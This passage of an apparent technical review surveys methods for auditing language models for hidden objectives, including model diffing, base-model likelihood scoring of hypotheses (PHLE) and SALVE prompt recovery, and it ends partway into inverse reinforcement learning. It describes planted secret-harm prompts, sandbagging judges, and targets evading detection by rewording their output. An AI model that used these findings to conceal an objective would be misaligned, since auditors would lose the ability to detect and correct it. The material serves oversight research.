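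They report two numbers for each description. The frequency $f$ is the share of pairs in which the judge chose an answer, and the accuracy $a$ is the share of those choices in which it picked the expected model. The net difference, calculated here from the published figures, is $f(2a-1)$, which equals VibeCheck's separability score. The first three descriptions below concern a small Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and the last concerns a preview release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

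| Description | Frequency | Accuracy | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 73.0% |
| Makes up information | 39.1% | 71.3% | 16.7% |
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 3.4% |
| Uses tables | 11.4% | 96.5% | 10.6% |

Harmful advice is the most worrying of these patterns, but it has the smallest net difference, so VibeCheck's threshold would have discarded it. The evidence for it is still strong. Its 3.4% frequency amounts to 17 of the 500 pairs, and the judge picked the fine-tuned model in all 17. If either model were equally likely to be picked, this would happen about once in 131,000 attempts, which remains significant after correcting for 500 candidates. An auditor who ranks patterns by the size of the difference could easily miss one like this.

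Using features and using language models alone gave similar accuracy and frequency. The descriptions from features were closer to the surface of the text. For example, they mentioned more frequent pipe and hyphen characters where the other approach reported more tables. Jiang and colleagues had found larger differences with features than with language models alone, but they measured the net difference on all the responses they compared, whereas Kempf and colleagues used held-out prompts. A direct count confirmed the undocumented increase in tables, which appeared in 0.7% of the stable Gemini version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's.

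### Agents that compare two models

In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an agent compares two models using prompts it writes itself. It can request up to five samples per prompt from both models and has at most ten turns to find and confirm a difference. The researchers first gave it two identical models, and it seldom reported a difference. Any auditor can run this control on a comparison method before trusting it.

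They then planted behaviours that occurred only under certain conditions, such as avoiding the letter "e" whenever a prompt contained quotation marks. The agent was better at identifying the behaviour than the condition. They also made subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer or differently indented code, and compared the agent with one that saw only the changed model. The agent that saw both models almost always scored higher. Once, the single-model agent missed the change in indentation and instead reported that the model named all the cats and dogs in its stories Barnaby. This habit probably predated the change, which a comparison with the original model would have shown.

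Google DeepMind applied the agent to pairs of released models and found a difference in their stories about someone brave in a given profession. Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used varied names and wrote about both men and women. Few people would have thought to test for that name, but its frequent use does not appear to reflect an objective.

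### A hidden assumption that both studies missed

Both studies also examined a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. This assumption is a hidden belief and not quite an objective, but looking for it is the closest test of the method on something a model conceals. Both studies found side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter answers with less formatting, but not the assumption itself.

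Kempf and colleagues investigated why. The model did assume a female user when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of their 1,000 prompts were suitable for revealing this assumption. They drew 200 answers to each of these 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of each model's answers assumed a female user, and the difference between the models was not significant. A further test with 513 suitable prompts found no significant difference either. The judge was also inconsistent. It classified one answer with the phrase "especially for women" as assuming a female user, but not another answer with the same phrase.

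Google DeepMind blames the model organism, whose fine-tuning caused damage that was more conspicuous than the change in its view of the user. The criticism of the test is fair, but a real model with a hidden objective will also differ from its predecessor in many harmless ways. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues more generally that comparisons with a base model have failed to isolate the unusual differences auditors want to find.

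Access to more than sampled outputs may help. *Diff Mining* compares the two models' scores for possible next word-pieces and finds traces of fine-tuning even on unrelated text. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* describes an agent that used differences in activations to identify the purpose of fine-tuning far better than agents that had only outputs. But the signal weakened when the training data included unrelated chats, so it may partly reflect how narrowly researchers train their model organisms.

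### From a habit to an objective

A confirmed pattern may have no objective behind it. Jiang and colleagues traced one such pattern to its source. In 10,000 training examples for Tulu 3, an openly documented model based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that certain features of mathematical prompts were correlated with the word "hope" in the answers, often in the phrase "I hope it is correct". They listed five prompt features that might trigger the phrase, wrote new prompts that varied these features, and found that Tulu used it mainly when a problem had several parts and involved a character. Tulu even did so with some coding problems, whereas Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B never did. The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that had written the training examples, though a reader might have taken it for modesty.

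To tell such explanations apart, an auditor can work out what each one predicts about untried prompts. The table lists these predictions for the chocolate example.

| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A rich style of cooking | More butter and cream too, but no effect outside recipes | Count other ingredients |
| Imitation of training examples | The habit depends on superficial features of the prompt | Vary these features one at a time |
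| An instruction in the system prompt | The habit disappears without the instruction | Use the same model with an empty system prompt |
| An objective of promoting chocolate | Chocolate also appears in gift ideas and party plans | Ask about these subjects |
| Pursuit of reward-model scores | Unrelated quirks appear in poems and health advice | Test for quirks not yet observed |

These explanations can overlap. Training examples may have taught the model to promote chocolate, and a system prompt may contain a hidden objective or just a harmless request for desserts. Investigators can also test a habit by asking for something that conflicts with it. One of Google DeepMind's planted behaviours was a preference for British spelling, and the agent noticed that the model changed American words even when told to copy a text exactly. If British spelling had only been a default, the model would probably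 have followed the instruction. But the behaviour came from a system prompt, so this test shows how strong a habit is, not where it comes from.

The last explanation in the table predicts habits in areas the auditor has not examined, as the held-out reward-model errors did for the trained Haiku. Suppose the auditor writes down ten such predictions and also tests many arbitrary quirks to estimate how often a guess is right by luck. If 10% of the arbitrary quirks turn up, the chance of at least four of the ten predictions coming true by luck is only about 1.3%, assuming they are independent. A rival explanation that makes the same ten predictions would gain just as much support, so the most useful predictions are those that differ between the explanations.

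None of these studies planted an objective with several unrelated habits and then tested whether the method could identify it. The trained Haiku would be a suitable target, with the original Haiku as the reference. The flattering and self-promoting models in *AuditBench* would be easier to start with. Comparing them with the original Llama 3.3 70B could reveal their habits, unless the side effects of fine-tuning obscure them.

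## Scoring outputs against named hypotheses with a base model

A proposer can describe only the differences it detects, and a hidden instruction can change a model's outputs in ways that neither people nor prompted models detect. The best-known example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a model that it loved owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. After they trained another copy of the model on these numbers, it also expressed a preference for owls, although the numbers have no apparent connection with owls.

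### What a list of numbers can carry

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with several animals. For example, a teacher model receives a system prompt about its love of cats and continues thousands of number sequences. The researchers discard any continuation that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. They fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining continuations, without the prompt about cats, and then ask it questions such as what its favourite animal is. Some students give answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

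The transfer was fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. As they made the addition larger, the effect rose and then fell, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the researchers tested it with the default prompt from its training, but in only 13% when they left the prompt empty. Before training, the rate was 9%.

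An auditor, however, only needs an owl-loving model to choose some digits slightly more often than another model would, and does not need a student to learn the preference. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to the places where teacher and student predict different digits, and leaving those places out of the training removed it. Other meaningless outputs can carry similar information. *I am large, I contain multitudes* reports that a model's yes-or-no answers to nonsensical questions were enough to carry a persona from one conversation to another.

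### A header for each hypothesis

Amram detects such traces with a method called persona-header likelihood evaluation, or PHLE. For each hypothesis about the target, the auditor writes a header, which is the opening of an imaginary document. It introduces a series of dialogues between people and an AI assistant and then describes the assistant, for example as one that loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The user's question follows, and after it the answer that the target actually gave. A base model then calculates how probable each word-piece of that answer is, without writing anything itself. If $h_A(q)$ is the header for hypothesis A followed by question $q$, and $x_t$ is the $t$-th word-piece of the answer, then

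$$\log P(x \mid h_A(q)) = \sum_t \log P(x_t \mid h_A(q), x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The score $\Lambda$ is this sum minus the corresponding sum under the header for hypothesis B. The auditor adds up the scores of $k$ answers to different questions. Amram also tried giving the base model the other answers as context, but this did worse than scoring each answer alone. The method requires only text from the target and no labelled examples.

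The persona selection model, an account of language models that Anthropic published in 2026, provides a theoretical reason to expect this to work. On this account, pre-training teaches a network to predict many kinds of character, and post-training selects one and refines it into the assistant. Predicting a character's words requires some model of what the character wants. In Anthropic's example, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story in which a man who secretly wants a job writes a lukewarm reference for an ex-colleague who has applied for it. If post-training only selects and refines such characters, a base model should already assign different probabilities to the words of an owl-loving assistant and a train-loving one.

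### How Amram tested it

Amram used Olmo 3 7B, which is openly published in both base and post-trained versions. The post-trained version produced the outputs under various hidden system prompts. Some gave the model a love of owls, eagles or trains. Others gave it a secret desire to harm the user or become the user's closest friend, but added that the situation offered no opportunity for this, so the model should act helpful, harmless and honest. Under each prompt, the model wrote 1,000 number sequences and answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change, four times each.

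Amram then removed overt signs from the text answers. A word filter discarded every answer that mentioned animals, nature or trains, which was 48% of the answers from the owl-loving model and 2% of those from the model with no hidden prompt. Another filter discarded every answer containing a word such as "harm" or "secret". Finally, Amram used Olmo itself as a judge and discarded any answer it classified as harmful or distinguishable from an ordinary assistant's.

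Amram gave the model prompted to be secretly harmful easy opportunities to do harm, such as a user who promised to follow any advice about $20,000 in savings. It gave harmful answers 5.8% of the time, the same as without the prompt. The experiment therefore tests whether a method can detect traces of an instruction that had no measurable effect on the rate of harmful answers.

Amram compared PHLE with two kinds of method. One kind consisted of prompted classifiers, the post-trained Olmo and GPT-4.1. Each model received the two real system prompts with one question and answer, and was asked for the letter of the prompt that had produced the answer. Amram took the difference between the log-probabilities of the two letters, averaged it over both orders of the prompts, and summed the results over $k$ answers.

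The other comparison used the model that had generated the outputs. Amram calculated the probability it gave each answer under each of the real system prompts. Apart from the effect of filtering, this gives the exact log-likelihood ratio, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other method can do better. An auditor would rarely have the exact prompts or the model's probabilities, but the result shows how much evidence the outputs contain.

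### Results from 30 outputs

The table gives the AUC from 30 outputs. Each classifier cell has the lower score first.

| Comparison | Output | Base model with headers | Prompted classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls and trains | Numbers | 0.96 | 0.61, 0.68 |
| Owls and eagles | Numbers | 0.84 | 0.76, 0.77 |
| Owls and no prompt | Numbers | 0.70 | 0.02, 0.21 |
| Secret harm and secret friend | Numbers | 0.52 | 0.33, 0.45 |
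| Owls and trains | Text | 0.96 | 0.85, 0.87 |
| Owls and eagles | Text | 0.82 | 0.53, 0.69 |
| Owls and no prompt | Text | 1.00 | about 0.5, 1.00 |
| Secret harm and no prompt | Text | 0.94 | 0.36, 0.48 |
| Secret harm and secret friend | Text | 0.88 | 0.64 at best |

PHLE's advantage is clearest for the secret intentions in text. The classifiers did about as well as PHLE on owls and eagles in numbers, and Olmo also separated the owl-loving answers from those with no prompt. Even after filtering, the owl-loving answers were hardly subliminal, since 56% used the word "I", compared with 4% of those with no prompt. PHLE could not distinguish the two secret intentions in number sequences.

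Amram's choice of main example favours the method somewhat. An earlier version of the paper featured owls and eagles in number sequences. When Amram corrected the classifiers to score both orders, they did as well as the base model on that example, and Amram made owls and trains the main example instead. The AUC of 0.96 for owls and trains is also somewhat higher than in the repeat runs.

A classifier with an AUC of 0.02 detects a real difference between the two sets of sequences, but it mistakes those written without a prompt for the owl-loving ones. GPT-4.1's AUC of 0.48 on secret harm, however, is indistinguishable from guessing.

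The base model misses much of the evidence in each answer. In distinguishing secret harm from no prompt, the generating model's own probabilities give an AUC of 0.97 from a single answer, compared with 0.62 for the base model's. By the square-root rule, the base model needs about 40 answers to match one answer scored by the generating model. With 30 answers, the base model's AUC is 0.94. If the sums are normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of innocent sets would then catch only about 71% of the secretly harmful ones.

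Amram repeated the experiments with Qwen2.5 7B and got better results on text. Using 30 answers, the Qwen base model distinguished the secret harm condition from no prompt with an AUC of 1.00, and from secret friendship with an AUC of 0.99. Results on number sequences were mixed.

### Two answers about a group assignment

One dilemma concerns a group member who does very little work but insists on contributing equally. The secretly harmful model advised talking privately with this person to explain the problem and agree on a fair solution, and bringing in the group or the instructor if needed. The secretly friendly model advised talking politely with the whole team about the uneven contributions, with a focus on group learning, and revisiting the tasks together.

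PHLE scored the harmful model's answer at +0.7 and the friendly model's answer at −1.4. The positive score means that the base model assigned the harmful model's answer a slightly higher probability under the secret-harm header. One nat of score is worth only about 0.3 nats of evidence in this comparison, so the odds are about 1.2 to 1 for harm and 1.5 to 1 for friendship, rather than the 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 that the raw scores imply.

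Both answers recommend doing something together, and Amram found no sign of a secret intention in them or in many others, though a reader who knows the labels may see friendliness in the word "politely". PHLE scored these two answers correctly, but with a single-answer AUC of 0.58, it puts 42% of such pairs in the wrong order. It becomes reliable only when its scores are summed over many answers.

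### Choosing among six prompts

An auditor will usually have more than two hypotheses. Amram therefore scored text answers under six headers and chose the header with the highest total score. This choice was correct 50% of the time with ten answers and 56% with 30, compared with 17% for guessing. The Qwen base model reached 70% with 30 answers from Qwen. The classifiers performed at chance, mainly because they attributed most answers to the model with no hidden prompt.

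Going from 10 to 30 answers helped less than expected if random noise were the only problem. Some headers make almost every answer more probable, which gives them an advantage that grows with each answer added. When Amram estimated these advantages on other questions and subtracted them, accuracy with 30 answers rose to between 62% and 65%.

Amram also had to leave out an obvious candidate, an assistant that is helpful, harmless and honest, because the base model gives any text by a post-trained assistant its highest probability under that description. The auditor most needs to include the hypothesis that there is no hidden prompt, and the header for it instead describes an assistant that reads each message and writes a reply. Whether the audit finds a hidden prompt therefore depends partly on how the auditor words that header.

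### Scoring one family's outputs with another's base model

Companies often keep the base versions of their models private, so an auditor may need to use another company's base model. The Qwen base model separated Olmo's secretly harmful answers from its ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.94 for Olmo's own base model. Olmo's base model did about as well on Qwen's answers as Qwen's own. The post-trained models transferred less well. Even when given the exact system prompts, Qwen's post-trained model reached an AUC of only 0.61 on Olmo's answers, and Olmo's reached 0.73 on Qwen's.

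Amram suggests that base models resemble each other because developers train them on similar text, while post-training differs more between companies. The base models' advantage over post-trained models was less consistent when distinguishing secret harm from secret friendship. On Olmo's answers, Qwen's base model scored 0.77 and its post-trained model 0.61. On Qwen's answers, Olmo's base model scored 0.68 and its post-trained model 0.66. The uncertainties were about 0.1.

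### What the headers respond to

A header pair might rank two models correctly for reasons unrelated to its content, and adding up scores over many answers would make the coincidence look convincing. To check for this, Amram scored each pair of models under headers written for other comparisons. The headers about animals and trains barely separated secret harm from no prompt. On secret harm against secret friendship, the animal headers ranked the models in the wrong order, and only the correct header pair worked. However, the owl, eagle and train headers separated owl-loving answers from answers with no prompt about equally well.

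A more serious problem appeared with a generic header, which described an assistant with a hidden intention and no opportunity to act on it but did not mention harm. Compared with the no-prompt header, it separated the secretly harmful answers from the ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.95, matching the specific header. It also separated the owl-loving answers from the ordinary ones with an AUC of 1.00, although the owl prompt contains no hidden intention. Amram concludes that the generic header mostly detects that the model received some system prompt.

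The same explanation could account for much of the 0.94 on secret harm against no prompt. The comparison with secret friendship is better evidence, because the two prompts differ only in the secret desire they state. PHLE still reached 0.88 there, but it needed specific headers. Headers about a "hidden harmful" and a "hidden benevolent" intention reached only 0.56 on Olmo and 0.79 on Qwen.

Rewording the headers mattered little for owls and trains, where the AUC from 30 outputs stayed between 0.87 and 1.00. The AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.77 when Amram kept the original headers but reworded the hidden prompt to tell Olmo only that it was fascinated by owls or trains, or that one of them was its favourite. An auditor cannot control how someone else worded a prompt, so these lower figures may be closer to what a real audit would achieve.

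Broader headers sometimes work. On Olmo's number sequences, a header about birds separated owl sequences from train sequences with an AUC of 0.85, against 0.91 for the owl header in the same run. Headers about animals in general and about dogs gave 0.72 to 0.73. On text, a header about any animal worked about as well as the owl header, so a high score for the owl header would not show that the animal was an owl.

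### From scores to odds

Scores from PHLE overstate the evidence because they vary more than the difference between the two models can explain. If scores are normally distributed with variance $v$ under both hypotheses, and their means differ by $d$, then raising a score by one nat raises the true log odds by $d/v$. For an exact log-likelihood ratio this must equal 1, so $v=d$. The difference between two scores, one from each model, then has mean $d$ and variance $2d$, which gives

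$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2d}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{d/2}\right).$$

For secret harm against no prompt, the difference in means implies an AUC of 0.75 from a single answer, but the measured value is 0.62. A header presumably changes the probabilities of many words that the real system prompt does not affect, which adds noise.

An auditor who can set the target's system prompt can correct for this. The auditor prompts the target with each hypothesis in turn, scores the resulting answers, whose origin is known, and fits $a$ and $b$ in

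$$P(A \mid \Lambda) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\Lambda+b)}}.$$

For a sum of $k$ answers, $kb$ replaces $b$. Amram tested the correction by fitting it on half of the questions and evaluating it on the other half. When comparing secret harm against no prompt with 30 answers, the raw scores gave the true hypothesis a geometric mean probability of 12%, worse than the 50% from ignoring the evidence. The correction raised this to 71%.

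Part of the error comes from the offset $b$. In this comparison, the sum of 30 scores must exceed about 11 nats before secret harm becomes the more likely hypothesis. An auditor who treated every positive sum as a sign of secret harm would wrongly flag many models that aren't secretly harmful.

The correction has to come from the same target and the same pair of hypotheses. Corrections fitted on the other model family were wrong by up to about a factor of ten, and a correction fitted on owls and eagles did worse than ignoring the evidence when Amram applied it to secret harm. Amram's test was also a best case, because the model under investigation also supplied the labelled answers. A model with a trained objective may respond differently when a prompt gives it the same objective.

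### Objectives that come from training

All of these intentions came from system prompts, whereas the objectives that most concern auditors come from training. To get closer to that case, Amram fine-tuned copies of Olmo on the filtered answers and sampled them without a system prompt. PHLE separated copies trained on secretly harmful answers from copies trained on secretly friendly ones with an AUC of 0.92, while the prompted classifiers scored 0.54 or lower.

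These copies may have learned a way of writing without acquiring any objective. The ones trained on secretly harmful answers were no more harmful than others, and those trained on numbers from an owl-loving model named owls as their favourite animal at most 2% of the time. Amram trained each copy only once, and each training run affects a model's outputs in its own way, so the 0.92 may partly reflect chance differences between runs. A better test would use a model such as the trained Haiku, whose objective affects its behaviour.

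Reinforcement learning could also weaken the assumption behind the method. The forum version of *The persona selection model* leaves open whether models will still resemble characters from pre-training as developers use more reinforcement learning. If they don't, a base model may have no description that fits them.

The evidence for PHLE comes from one independent researcher's preprint, which tested models with about 7 billion parameters. Amram has published the code and results, but no other team appears to have replicated the method or published a reply. PHLE also requires someone to name the right hypothesis in advance. If the list omits it, PHLE will still rank one of the wrong hypotheses highest.

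### When a model's probabilities and its answers disagree

The post-trained Olmo's probabilities identify its secretly harmful answers almost perfectly, but the model does no better than chance when asked which prompt produced them. It has the same two prompts in both cases. Linguists had found milder forms of this gap. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared direct tests of a model's probabilities with questions about language. For the fragment "The keys to the cabinet", a direct test checks whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", while a question quotes the fragment and asks which word is most likely to come next. Across six models, the direct tests generally did as well or better.

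Having written a text may not help a model judge it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The models did well both when asked for a judgement and when scored by the probabilities they gave the sentences, but the two measures agreed only weakly. A model's judgements also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted the probabilities of a very similar model, such as one trained from a different random start.

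The gap may shrink or reverse in larger models. Song and colleagues found that probabilities gave more accurate results in models below 70 billion parameters, while prompting was more accurate in models with 70 billion or more. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested whether models can identify which word to stress, as in "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK". Probabilities beat chance in all 17 models, but Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters did much better when prompted to choose between two sentences, with up to 95% accuracy. Pasternak attributes this to models rarely producing such emphasis unprompted, which distorts the probabilities of both sentences.

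Amram's 7-billion-parameter models are in the size range where probabilities usually do better. GPT-4.1 also failed to detect the secret intentions, but it was judging another model's answers. A large model judging its own outputs might do better, and so might a classifier with a different prompt. Amram's classifiers had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first, and were given only one answer at a time. Nobody has tested whether GPT-4.1 could detect the secret intentions by reading 30 answers together.

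The wording of a question can greatly affect what a model reports about itself. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) altered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations to represent a concept such as death or truth, then asked the model whether anyone had done so. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without the change and 0.3% with it, although the model's middle layers clearly registered the difference. After the model had read a document about how it might detect such changes, the probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. A similar document lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75% to 38%, so there may be no single best prompt. Some models need less help, such as Claude Opus 4.1, which in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sometimes detected an injected concept and named it correctly after a simple explanation that this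 could happen.

### Whether a base model could underperform on purpose

A post-trained model used as a judge could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by recognising a hidden objective and answering that there is none. Amram argues that a base model cannot sandbag in the same way, because it supposedly has no intentions of its own and the auditor never asks for its verdict.

Base models are probably not neutral. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained base models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them what an AI assistant would do in situations involving deception, power seeking, sandbagging and other subjects. A model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate fell to 9% when about 1% of the training data was additional documents about AI systems behaving well. These choices show what a base model expects of AI assistants,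 and PHLE depends on such expectations because its headers describe an AI assistant. Two base models with different training data could therefore score the same answers differently, though nobody has tested this.

Biased expectations are a different problem from sandbagging, which is harder for a base model than for a prompted judge. A prompted judge can hide what it has found by changing one letter. To hide an objective from PHLE, a base model would have to give the wrong probabilities to many ordinary words, and only under certain headers. Ordinary pre-training seems unlikely to produce this, but a developer could deliberately train a base model to do it, and testing the model on other text would not reveal the problem. Using another developer's base model reduces this risk but makes the scores somewhat less accurate.

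The target can evade PHLE more easily by writing differently. When Amram told the models not to mention their favourite animal or trains, and adjusted the headers to match, the AUC for owls and eagles in text fell from 0.82 to 0.56. For owls and trains in number sequences, which had no such mentions to remove, it fell from 0.96 to 0.60. However, the same instruction made the owl-loving model's sequences easier to tell from those generated with no prompt. Amram did not ask the models to avoid detection, and describes the claim that evasion would be difficult as speculative. A more capable model that knew about the method might conceal its objective more consistently.

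## Recovering an objective that nobody has named

An auditor who cannot name the right hypothesis can try to compute the objective from the outputs. One group of researchers searches for a plain-language prompt that would have led a known model to write those outputs. Others estimate a reward function, which scores every possible output, and explain the target's behaviour as an attempt to get high scores.

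### Why the true prompt fits best

The case for searching over prompts comes from Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They study number sequences from a model with a hidden system prompt about an animal, the same kind of data that Amram scored. Let $s^*$ be the hidden prompt, $q$ a question and $x$ the model's answer. The loss of a candidate prompt $s$ is

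$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(x \mid q, s)\right],$$

which is low if the model finds the answers probable under $s$. Adding and subtracting $\log P(x \mid q, s^*)$ splits this into two terms:

$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_q\, H\big(P(\cdot \mid q, s^*)\big) + \mathbb{E}_q\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid q, s^*)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid q, s)\big).$$

The first term is the entropy of the answers under the true prompt, which is the same for every candidate. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero when $s = s^*$, so no prompt can have a lower expected loss than the true one. This is in effect hypothesis scoring where the list contains every possible prompt and the generating model computes the scores.

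Hu and colleagues also argue that the minimum is unique. They extend a proof that two different inputs almost never put a language model in the same final internal state, and conclude that two different prompts almost never give the same output probabilities. The proof assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round. It also doesn't establish how much the probabilities differ, so telling apart two prompts that differ only by a comma may take an enormous sample. Confusing those two wouldn't matter to an auditor, who only needs the meaning, but a prompt with an unrelated meaning could also come close to the minimum.

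Real data don't quite satisfy the assumptions either. In the main experiment, the researchers sampled from the Qwen model with settings that exclude improbable word-pieces and discourage repetition, then filtered its answers for correct formatting.

### Turning a soft prompt into words

Nobody can try every prompt, so Hu and colleagues built an approximate search called SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization). SALVE replaces the system prompt with a soft prompt of 128 lists of numbers, which the model takes as input in place of word-pieces. The lists don't have to correspond to real words. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers to reduce the loss on the collected outputs, while the model's weights stay fixed.

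The model can sometimes translate a soft prompt, which people cannot read, into words. SALVE puts the soft prompt where the system prompt belongs, asks the model to repeat its system prompt, and prefills the start of the reply. The model often gives a generic answer, such as "You are a helpful assistant", or repeats the request.

To get better answers, SALVE searches one sentence at a time. The model first proposes 64 opening sentences. SALVE inserts each as an ordinary system prompt, measures the loss on 256 of the outputs, and keeps the four with the lowest loss. The model then proposes 16 continuations of each, and the process repeats for up to 12 rounds. SALVE returns the prompt with the lowest loss from any stage. Searching by sentence works because the loss of a prompt's opening generally predicts the loss of the whole prompt. A run takes about an hour and a half on one A100 GPU.

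### Naming the animal from number sequences

For the main test, the researchers told Qwen2.5 7B to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and collected 10,000 number sequences for each animal. They ran every search method five times per animal. The last column of the table shows how often the model named the animal as its favourite when given the recovered prompt.

| Prompt | Average loss | Runs that named the animal | Animal named as favourite |
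|---|---|---|---|
| The true prompt | 0.410 | | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| No prompt | 0.523 | | 4% |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |

LARGO, which SALVE builds on, also puts a soft prompt into words but doesn't search sentence by sentence. Its best prompt for the owl data described an enthusiast for "Bumblebee like birds". Picking the best of several hundred complete answers from the same soft prompt also identified the animal in 18 runs, so the sentence search was not essential here.

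OPRO uses a language model as the prompt optimiser. In each of 50 rounds, GPT-5.4-mini received example sequences and the losses of earlier attempts, then proposed eight new prompts. Its best prompt for the cat data described "a strict numeric puzzle solver". When the hidden prompt instead told Qwen to use only the digits 6 and 7, OPRO recovered the instruction in all five runs. A language model that proposes descriptions can therefore recover a hidden instruction on its own, but only if the pattern is visible in the text.

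GBDA, which searches over word-pieces directly, closed 63% of the gap in loss between no prompt and the true prompt, not far below SALVE's 76%, but its prompts were gibberish. This is a reason for caution about the identifiability argument, because many strings apparently fit the outputs fairly well and the theorem only rules out ties at the exact minimum. SALVE's prompts are readable because it considers only what the model would say when asked for its instructions. That restriction could introduce a bias that a low loss wouldn't necessarily reveal.

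SALVE also named the animal from sequences that had almost no effect on another model trained on them. Both Llama models in the study showed very little subliminal learning, yet SALVE could still recover the prompt from their data. If training on a model's outputs fails to transfer a preference, an auditor should therefore not conclude that the outputs carry no trace of it.

### Mixed data, steered models and selected preferences

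Hu and colleagues next replaced part of each set of 10,000 sequences with random numbers or with sequences that Qwen generated under its default prompt. As the share of biased sequences grew, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same share at which training on the mixture began to change a model's stated preference. SALVE is useful for screening training data because it tends to detect a preference when training on the data would transfer it to a model.

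The test most similar to detecting a trained objective used activation steering. The researchers trained a vector on 50 answers that named the target animal, then added the vector to the model's activations while the model wrote number sequences. No system prompt mentioned the animal, so there was no true prompt to recover. SALVE named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs: 14 of 36 with Qwen, 5 of 36 with Llama and 3 of 36 with Olmo.

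Even some of these successes would not have helped an auditor. The researchers counted a run as successful if the recovered prompt contained the animal's name or a synonym. One successful prompt for dogs was a request for a sentence using the words "dog, cat, owner, park, play", which gives an auditor no reason to suspect dogs rather than cats. In another 36 runs, the search tested a prompt that mentioned the right animal but returned a different prompt with a lower loss. The researchers suggest that a generic prompt sometimes fits steered outputs better than one about the animal, in which case a more thorough search would not help.

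A third experiment used preference data, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. The researchers wrote one prompt describing an extremely sycophantic assistant and another describing an evil one. For each prompt, they selected the 25,000 pairs, out of 740,000, where the prompt most increased a small Olmo model's preference for the marked answer. Training on these pairs made all five tested models more sycophantic or more misaligned.

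They then ran SALVE with the training loss for preferences instead of the loss above. Another model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about what the training would change. At least one guess was right 65% of the time for sycophancy and 75% for misalignment. The rate was nearly always zero on randomly chosen pairs. But one search on the random pairs returned an empty prompt, which still scored 40% on one of the traits, presumably because sycophancy and misalignment are obvious guesses. SALVE often worked even with models other than the one that had selected the pairs.

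### Which model to search with

SALVE needs a model's weights because gradient descent has to pass through them. In the experiments on number sequences, the search used the same model that had generated the outputs. An auditor could do the same if a company deployed an openly published model with a secret system prompt. Auditors with only black-box access to a closed model would have to run the search on a different model, which the researchers tried only with preference data.

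All the tests on number sequences used 10,000 outputs, while Amram used 30 to choose between named hypotheses. A smaller set may be enough if the content is more distinctive. In another experiment, SALVE worked from 317 harmful training examples written in a cipher that the searching model had learned. For every combination of cipher and model, at least one of four runs returned a prompt that mentioned or requested harmful activity. Recovering a faint preference would probably take more than 317 examples.

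If the objective is in the weights, a perfect search on the target itself would return the default prompt, because the target wrote its outputs under that prompt and, by the theorem, it has the lowest loss. The auditor would instead have to search with a reference model, looking for a prompt that makes the reference write like the target. Hu and colleagues propose using text optimisation to compare two models in this way but leave it to future work.

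If no prompt makes the reference write exactly like the target, the search returns the closest one, which may describe whatever difference affects the most words, such as shorter answers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a single prompt may capture only the most salient effects, and suggest recovering several prompts from different parts of the data. Recovered prompts can also contain invented details. For example, one recovered from the sycophancy data describes an assistant that gives only compliments but is very judgmental about carbs.

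### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

Reinforcement learning is a way to find behaviour that earns a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 for the reverse problem of finding a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

For language models, the connection between the two is unusually direct. Post-training usually rewards good outputs but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. If $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $R$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, training aims to maximise

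$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[R(q,x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The best possible model $\pi_E$ multiplies each output's original probability by $\exp(R(q,x)/\beta)$ and divides by a constant $Z(q)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(q,x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_E(x \mid q)}{\pi_0(x \mid q)} + \beta\log Z(q).$$

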